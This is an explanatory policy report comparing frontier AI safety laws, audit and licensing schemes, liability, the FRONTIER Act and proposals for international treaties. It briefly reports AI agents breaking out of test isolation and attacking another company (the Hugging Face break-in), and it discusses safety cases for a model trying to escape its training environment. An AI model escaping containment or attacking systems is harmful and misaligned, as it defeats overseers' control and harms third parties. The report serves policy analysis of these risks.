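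The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

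An auditor could therefore discover that a company ignored its own framework, which the public can't easily do. But auditing compliance can't make up for a lax framework. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence.

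Three states can set the rules for most of the country because developers offer the same models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* considers federal legislation unlikely in the near term. A federal law could still override the state rules, and SB 53's own terms state that it does not apply where that happens.

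### The federal government

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells federal agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cybersecurity abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

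The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It also describes a shift in emphasis from the safety of AI systems, under a 2023 order that Trump rescinded, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The current order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model wouldn't be covered just because it could help make a biological weapon. Although participation is voluntary, the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

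The NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes, and that the order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. Some secrecy is hard to avoid when the test concerns cyberattacks, so a second set of qualified assessors is more valuable.

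### China

China's main binding rules apply to services offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Measures deal largely with illegal content, discrimination, personal data and intellectual property.

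China's generative AI rules do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover an internal test like OpenAI's. They also do not require a frontier safety framework. For catastrophic risks, China has relied more on voluntary measures, such as the industry commitments of December 2024.

### The laws compared

| | Whom does it bind? | What triggers a duty? | What must the developer show? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
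|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (systemic-risk duties) | Providers that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU | Training above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission; serious incidents | Evaluations, risk reduction, cybersecurity and incident reports | The AI Office, which can test models itself | Orders to correct; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
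| **California SB 53** | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Crossing the thresholds, releasing a model, internal use, a critical incident | Published framework, release reports, summaries of internal risks, incident reports within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
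| **New York RAISE Act** (from 2027) | Developers above California's thresholds with models in New York | California's triggers, plus operating in the state | California's documents, a disclosure statement, incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Illinois SB 315** (phased in 2027–2028) | Developers above California's thresholds | California's triggers, plus operating in the state and a yearly audit date | New York's documents and an annual audit report | An auditor the developer hires; the state emergency agency; the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
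| **Executive Order 14409** | Federal agencies; developers only if they volunteer | An NSA decision about cyber capabilities | Nothing compulsory; developers may offer up to 30 days' access | The NSA and other agencies | No penalty for developers |
| **China's Interim Measures** | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Offering a service that could influence opinion | A security assessment and a registered algorithm | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

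### Compute thresholds

The EU and all three states use training compute to decide which models to cover. A developer can estimate it before training begins with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only these "active" parameters count.

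A model with 400 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens would need:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This total is twelve times the EU's threshold but only 20% above the one in California's SB 53. If the developer used 40 trillion tokens instead, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10^25. The model would probably be almost as capable and would still be far above the EU's threshold, but SB 53 would no longer cover it. The developer could easily bring the model back under SB 53 by accident, because the law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Another 5 × 10^24 operations of either would raise the total to 1.01 × 10^26.

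The usual objection is that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If, for illustration, the amount they need halved every year, then after three years they could match a 10^26 model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, well below California's threshold, and after four years they would be below Europe's as well. Models also use more computation after training. A model that spends longer reasoning about a problem, or makes many attempts at it, can outperform a larger one that answers immediately. SB 53's formula includes computation used to modify the model, but not the computation a finished model uses to answer.

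From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 each year and recommend whether to update them, according to the text on GovBuddy. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on both criteria. The legislature would have to pass any change. It also acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

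The EU built in more flexibility. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it, and can change the threshold without new legislation. The provider of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model does not belong in the category. Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem by using direct tests of cyber capabilities, but because the threshold is classified, developers can't know in advance whether it will cover their models.

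Compute is probably still the best first filter, because including a harmless model means some paperwork for its developer, whereas missing a dangerous one could lead to much greater harm. That is a reason to set the threshold low and let a regulator add models that fall below it. Europe's law comes closer to this than the American laws do.

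## What stricter national rules have been proposed?

In Europe and the United States, a developer can still train and release a frontier model without prior approval. Proposals for stricter rules take three main forms. Licensing would require such approval, and liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause. Independent verification would have licensed private bodies check developers against a standard set by government.

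### Licensing

Under a licensing law, a developer could not train or release a model above a certain threshold until a public authority approved it. The developer would have to show that the model was safe enough, whereas to fine a company under California's SB 53, the state must show that the company broke the law. Inconclusive evidence would therefore hold up a model under a licensing law but not under SB 53.

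The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) describes an early version of such rules. The institute, an advocacy group, modeled its proposal on the US Food and Drug Administration. Before training and again before deployment, developers would have to convince government-appointed experts that they met the safety requirements. They would register their training plans, and auditors would examine their cybersecurity and their models. The most capable systems would need a kill switch that nobody could remove. The institute also wanted numerical limits on the probability of various harms, as in aviation and nuclear power, and an immediate pause on any system that fell short.

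Its main argument was that companies acknowledged the risks but were unable or unwilling to slow down, so voluntary guidelines would not be enough. OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, but only after its agents attacked another company.

### What a safety case would have to show

An applicant for a licence would probably submit a safety case, a structured argument that its model is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

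Suppose a developer wants to continue a run in which a model is learning to use tools. Its safety case might claim that the run will not lead to a catastrophe even if the model tries to break out of its training environment. To support that, the developer would have to show several things:

- Tests reveal what the model can do now, and there are good grounds for expecting its abilities to stay within a stated limit until the next round of tests.
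- The model cannot reach the internet or other computers, and skilled people who tried to get out of the environment failed.
- If the model got out anyway, staff would notice and could stop it before it did serious damage.
- Outsiders cannot steal the model.
- The developer has decided in advance which results would make it stop the run.

A safety case for OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 would have had to claim that the isolation would hold, and it did not. Monitoring was a doubtful backup because it did not cover every training run. A reviewer could have found that gap by asking for a list of monitored runs, but the flaws in the isolation would have been much harder to find in advance.

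A safety case is also harder to make for training than for deployment, because the system keeps changing and the developer would have to renew the argument as the model improved. A safety case amounts to a licence application only if somebody outside the company can reject it. Google DeepMind's safety cases, by contrast, go to an internal body.

### The case against a gatekeeper

An official may be unable to tell a good safety case from a bad one. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that CAISI needs to build expertise and credibility before it takes on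 more, and that several sources of expertise are better than "a single institutional gatekeeper".

Models also change too often for a single approval to mean much. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers update their models almost weekly, and that thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed some that were plainly at the frontier.

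OpenAI has an obvious interest in avoiding a regulator that can refuse it approval, but the shortage of expertise is real. Supporters of licensing can reply that ignorance is a reason to make developers prove their models are safe. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, its developer could release it under OpenAI's scheme but not under a licensing scheme. Refusing approval can also do harm, since the delayed model might have sped up medical research. Licensing therefore makes most sense for the few models whose worst outcome is far worse than a delay of some months. Frequent updates are a smaller problem, because the regulator could require a new approval only when a change made a model substantially more capable.

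An evaluation before public release would also have missed the main model in the Hugging Face incident, but the periodic outside assessments that OpenAI proposes for internal use might have covered it.

OpenAI has since asked for firmer rules, supporting mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

### Liability

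Liability law makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. No official has to approve a model or know which precautions work. The developer, which usually knows most about its own model, chooses the precautions and pays for the harm if it chooses badly.

The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to be liable for any harm their models contributed to, even if someone had stolen the model first. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for AI liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. OpenAI has also said the law should preserve accountability for severe harms and not offer "blanket safe harbors".

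The trouble is that a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns. Suppose a model might cause $1 trillion of harm and its developer is worth $50 billion. The chance of the catastrophe is 2%, and a precaution costing $2 billion would cut it to 1%. The expected benefits are:

For society: (2% − 1%) × $1 trillion = $10 billion

For the firm: (2% − 1%) × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

The precaution would cost $2 billion and save society $10 billion in expectation, so it is worth taking. But a court could order the firm to pay the full trillion, and the firm would still be bankrupt after the first $50 billion. The precaution therefore saves the firm only $0.5 billion in expected damages, and the firm declines to take it. Lawyers and economists call such a firm "judgment-proof".

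The firm would find the precaution worthwhile only if it were worth at least $200 billion, since 1% of that is $2 billion. If the precaution cost $9 billion, which would still be a bargain for society, the firm would have to be worth $900 billion. Even these figures understate the problem, because much of an AI company's value comes from the future profits investors expect, which could vanish after a catastrophe, just when the victims needed the money.

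One remedy is to require developers to carry insurance. Another is to charge them much more than the actual damage for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose the $2 billion precaution would also cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 20% to 10%. If the firm had to pay only for the actual harm, this would add just $0.1 billion to its expected savings. If courts charged $16 billion for such an accident, the reduction in risk would add $1.6 billion, for a total of $2.1 billion, and the firm would take the precaution. But courts may be reluctant to award damages of sixteen times the harm, and a near miss that hurts nobody may not lead to a lawsuit.

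Liability is therefore most useful for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, while somebody has to check the developer's precautions beforehand when the potential harm is larger.

### Ball's bargain

Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and proposes that government authorise and oversee several private bodies to do that checking. These bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. They would assess a whole company, including its internal models and research practices, rather than approve a single model that might change the following week.

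Joining would be voluntary. A developer that joined would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return the law would protect it from tort liability (private claims for damages) when customers misused its models. Ball is a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach.

Immunity may be too small a reward for the precautions that matter most. In the example above, the firm's expected liability without the precaution is 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. Even if the whole risk came from misuse by customers, immunity would be worth at most $1 billion to the firm, so it would still decline to take the $2 billion precaution to qualify. Immunity should work better as an incentive to prevent smaller, more frequent harms, such as fraud, because a firm expects to pay for those in full.

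### California's two laws

California adopted parts of this idea in two laws signed in September 2026, but left out Ball's reward. Fathom was the source of the first bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Academic institutions can apply, as can companies and non-profits. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation over problems such as conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports.

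Developers do not have to hire one of these bodies. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A good audit may help the developer in court, but it does not give the protection that Ball proposed. This seems a sensible compromise, since a court can still ask whether the auditor missed something.

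Legislators narrowed the bill considerably before it passed. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have set up a commission and covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has no commission and defines a covered audit as an examination of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The government was supposed to set the level of acceptable risk for verifiers to check against, but the law doesn't set one.

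The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must not have interests that would impair their independence, and must not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate it, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

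An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later still has a reason to be lenient.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal is much stronger. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with other sponsors on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

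| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; hire an independent auditor every year; register |
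| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The bill would close some of the gaps in the state laws. A loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody died or was injured, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. But the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to do more with less computation, the bill would cover fewer of the dangerous models, and only Congress could correct this.

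#### What the verifier checks

Verifiers would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

This standard could excuse a good deal of carelessness. In the liability example, a 2% chance of $1 trillion in harm is an expected loss of $20 billion. If the model had expected benefits of $30 billion, it would meet the standard without the $2 billion precaution, even though the precaution would save five times its cost. A better standard would also require the developer to take every precaution worth its cost.

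The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to give its opinion of that explanation. The bill does not clearly require the developer to follow the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's regulations could specify when it must.

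#### Emergency orders

If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to ten years in prison.

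This would let the government stop a model, but unlike in a licensing system, the government would bear the burden of proof. The developer could continue until the Secretary had grounds to intervene, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. That would be a considerable improvement, since a risk may become obvious only when it is too late for an order to help.

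#### Pre-emption and the November elections

The original bill would bar states from requiring AI developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill targets. States could still enforce protections for children, rules on how people use AI, and general laws such as ordinary liability law. AB 1405 would probably survive because its duties fall on auditors.

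The three state laws are already very similar, which weakens supporters' argument that pre-emption would avoid a patchwork of state rules. The pre-emption also has no end date, so states could not respond if the federal rules proved too weak and Congress failed to update them. In contrast, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a separate pre-emption clause in the sponsors' wider AI package that would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

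CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported parts of the bill. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. But OpenAI also wants Congress to pre-empt state laws on frontier safety, and that part of the bill soon came into question.

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits concerning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

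The federal law would then be a minimum that states could exceed. That seems better than freezing state law while the technology is so uncertain, but someone would have to decide which laws are less strict. For example, New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million per violation. The original FRONTIER Act sets the maximum at $1 million but counts each day as a new violation, so its maximum penalty is lower for a violation that lasts a day but higher for one that lasts a week.

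### Would developers shop for lenient verifiers?

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Fathom expects competition to improve verifiers' methods, but competition could also reward the verifier that finds the fewest problems. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could switch to another agency.

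AI verifiers might be even more dependent on their customers. One of the bill's sponsors said it focuses on only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), so a verifier could easily get most of its income from one of them.

The main defence against lenient verifiers is that they can lose their licences. A catastrophe would expose a lenient verifier, but if the 2% risk in the earlier example were a yearly risk, the verifier could expect to collect fees for about 50 years first. To deter leniency, the government therefore needs a way to detect it before a catastrophe. The bill would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to see whether it reproduced the verifier's findings. If the government repeated one report in five, a verifier that produced two a year would be checked about every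 two and a half years.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved fell short of the standard, even if they had not yet harmed anyone. This would not apply if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer did not carry out. The exception would give verifiers a good reason to report what they find.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers to be careful. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The immunity changes little for a $1 trillion harm, because a verifier could pay even less of it than the developer could. But the bill also counts $1 billion of damage as catastrophic, and a well-insured verifier might be able to pay for that. Immunity may persuade more organisations to enter the market,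 but it may also make them less careful about harms of this size.

The government would also need experts to check the verifiers, and the scarcity of such experts was one of the arguments against licensing. Repeating a fifth of the assessments takes far fewer experts than doing them all, so private verification would ease the shortage but not end it. Congress could reduce the temptation further by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers to developers and collect the fees, so that no verifier could win or keep a customer by being lenient.

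## What has been proposed between states?

If a country makes its own AI developers slow down, developers elsewhere may take the lead. This is the main argument for an agreement between states, but no agreement yet limits how frontier models are trained. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention was the first legally binding treaty on AI, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Proposals for stricter agreements are mostly modelled on nuclear inspection, shared scientific laboratories, or bargains that offer technology in exchange for restraint.

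### Inspection and the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. States declare what they have, and inspectors count it, take samples and install cameras.

An AI agency could control a scarce physical input, as nuclear governance does. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and a frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips, which only a few manufacturers can make. The IAEA also sends teams to nuclear plants to interview staff and find out how seriously they take safety. Such interviews would work in an AI company with little change.

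Measuring would be harder for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas the computation needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling. A developer can also copy a finished model onto a few disks, after which counting chips no longer helps. From outside, a chip used for forbidden training looks much the same as one running a model that answers customers' questions.

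The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish violations itself. It reports them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. An AI agency would mostly be inspecting those two countries, so it would need some other penalty. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whole countries against common standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites research that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement, which gives this approach some support. But the trade restrictions would be a weak threat against the two largest producers of AI unless at least one of them joined.

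### Joint research and CERN

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member states share particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Several proposals would have states share a laboratory for advanced AI in the same way. The Joint AI Safety Laboratory proposed by Tolga Bilge would be the only place allowed to use more than 10^23 operations to train a model, and its own limit would be 2.5 × 10^25. California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, four times the laboratory's limit.

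Like CERN, a joint AI laboratory would let countries share the cost and would appeal to researchers, who might prefer a well-equipped public laboratory to an inspectorate. But CERN can publish its results without putting anyone in danger, while a joint AI laboratory might have to keep its most important discoveries secret. CERN also never needed a monopoly, and any country was free to build its own accelerator. Bilge's laboratory would make sense only if everyone else stopped, so it would also need something like the IAEA.

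### Sharing the benefits

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could offer similar terms to countries that have no frontier developers and would otherwise gain little by joining.

The same AI model may be able to design a drug and plan a cyberattack, whereas a nuclear power station is not itself a weapon. But a supplier can cut off a customer who uses a model over the internet more easily than it can take back a reactor. An agreement could therefore give countries access to models fairly safely, as long as it did not give them the weights. The offer of access would give the United States and China little reason to join, because they already have the technology.

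### Two draft treaties

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, published in March 2025, proposes a conditional treaty that would let developers continue above a compute threshold unless testers found the risk unacceptable. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a much stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. MIRI's researchers expect that building it with present methods would probably kill everyone.

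| | Conditional AI safety treaty | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | States, for civilian and military models; the United States and China would have to join | States, in a coalition led by the United States and China |
| What triggers a duty? | A compute threshold that AI security institutes would set and revise | Monitoring above 10^22 training operations; a ban above 10^24, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model |
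| What must the developer show? | That the model poses no unacceptable risk, and that its security and management are adequate | That it is staying below the limits |
| Who checks? | Public institutes test the models; accredited private auditors can examine security and governance | An international technical body, helped by states' own intelligence |
| What follows a breach? | The state must pause the model's development; no penalty for a state that refuses | Action by other states, which can include seizing chips, cyber sabotage and military force |

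The conditional treaty relies on several audits because no single one is good enough. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The institutes would test a model repeatedly during training, with access to its inner workings, while other auditors checked whether anyone could steal it and whether managers took risk seriously. The developer would have to convince an institute that the model was safe enough, so it would bear the burden of proof, as it does under licensing.

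But the treaty leaves its most important number, the compute threshold, blank. Other proposals put it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Testing is another problem, because an institute may get the necessary access and security clearance only for models developed in its own country. The treaty would therefore probably depend on institutes accepting one another's results. If the American institute approved an American model, China would have to trust that result. The American government would also be responsible for stopping the company that developed the model, perhaps while hoping to use the model itself.

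MIRI's agreement would avoid arguments over test results because no result would allow a developer to exceed the cap. People could continue to use existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of GPT-4, which by common estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2022, twenty times the cap. The agreement would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, since developers could otherwise train increasingly dangerous models without exceeding the cap.

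Under MIRI's design, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A rough calculation shows why the number is so low. An H100 manages perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so:

16 × (4 × 10^14) = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

A group that stayed just below the chip limit would need five years to reach the training cap, but less than three weeks to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring would begin. Small violations would therefore be easy to hide. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

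### How could anyone check?

Manufacturers and sellers could report every transfer of AI chips to an international registry, and each chip could carry an identifier that reveals its location. Software built into the chips might also detect when somebody connects too many of them. Those features need more research, and owners would have to retrofit or replace the chips they already have. A state that makes its own chips could leave some off the registry. China is building up its own chip industry and has placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

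Many AI developers rent their computing power from cloud companies. These companies could verify their customers' identities and report how much computing power they use, much as banks report suspicious customers. This would not cover developers that own their data centres, and a customer could evade it by dividing its work among several companies.

**Data centres.** Satellites, infrared cameras and electricity records can reveal large data centres, but how well they work depends on the limit they are supposed to enforce. Suppose a state wants to complete a secret training run in 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. At the same speed per chip, it would need:

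For 10^26 operations: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

For 10^24 operations: 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 290 chips

If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the larger run needs around 40 megawatts and the smaller one 0.4. A satellite has a reasonable chance of finding the larger site, but the smaller one would fit in an ordinary factory. Enforcing a low cap such as MIRI's therefore depends on an accurate registry of where the chips are, and remote surveillance can't make up for errors in it.

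**Inspections.** Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice. No state did so in the convention's first 25 years, possibly because the demand is itself a serious accusation. Routine inspections don't carry that accusation. But inspectors at a data centre would see only racks of machines unless they could examine what the machines were computing, which could expose trade secrets or military work.

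**Whistleblowers.** A secret project needs skilled staff, and any of them might talk. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A 17-year delay would be far too long for an AI treaty. An AI project could also need far fewer people, and fewer still as AI takes over more of the research.

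*International Agreements on AI Safety* rates customs and financial records as the most feasible of these methods today and features inside the chips as the least feasible. But the chip features would help most in enforcing a low cap. A treaty signed soon would have to start with a cap high enough for existing methods to enforce, or carry a substantial risk of cheating.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

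Governments are nowhere near agreeing to either treaty. The international AI summits began with Britain's "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 and produced the Seoul commitments the following year. At the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. India held an "AI Impact Summit" in 2026. The changing names reflect a wider agenda that gives less attention to extreme risks.

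In the summer of 2026, all 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, informed by a report from a new UN scientific panel. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the G7 countries had brought AI executives to meet with their leaders at their own summit in Évian, while China was preparing to host its World AI Conference. The Global Dialogue includes countries that the G7 leaves out, but it is a forum for discussion and cannot bind anyone.

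Talks between the United States and China matter more for limiting frontier models. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI, according to a history from Fudan University, and the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The two presidents still agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

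Under President Trump, the United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI only in September 2026, as Chen (2026) had reported they would in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The two texts are almost identical, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

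The incident channel is useful only if each government finds out about incidents in time. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first have to require companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no such federal law, and the state laws require reports only to state agencies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries, found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. OpenAI published its statement on the Hugging Face break-in eight days after the break-in ended, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing would have been of little use before then if neither government knew about it.

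Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. Trump added they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

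The military understanding is nearly as vague. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. China's account says Xi wanted AI to remain under human control but sets no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. The Czech report also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval is enough, the agreement would permit almost anything armies are likely to want.

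Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United States was trying to reduce China's computing power while discussing shared risks with it. A treaty that tracked chips would need China's help to find them, and China has little reason to help if the United States might use the information to enforce export controls. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

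### Would an agreement be worth having?

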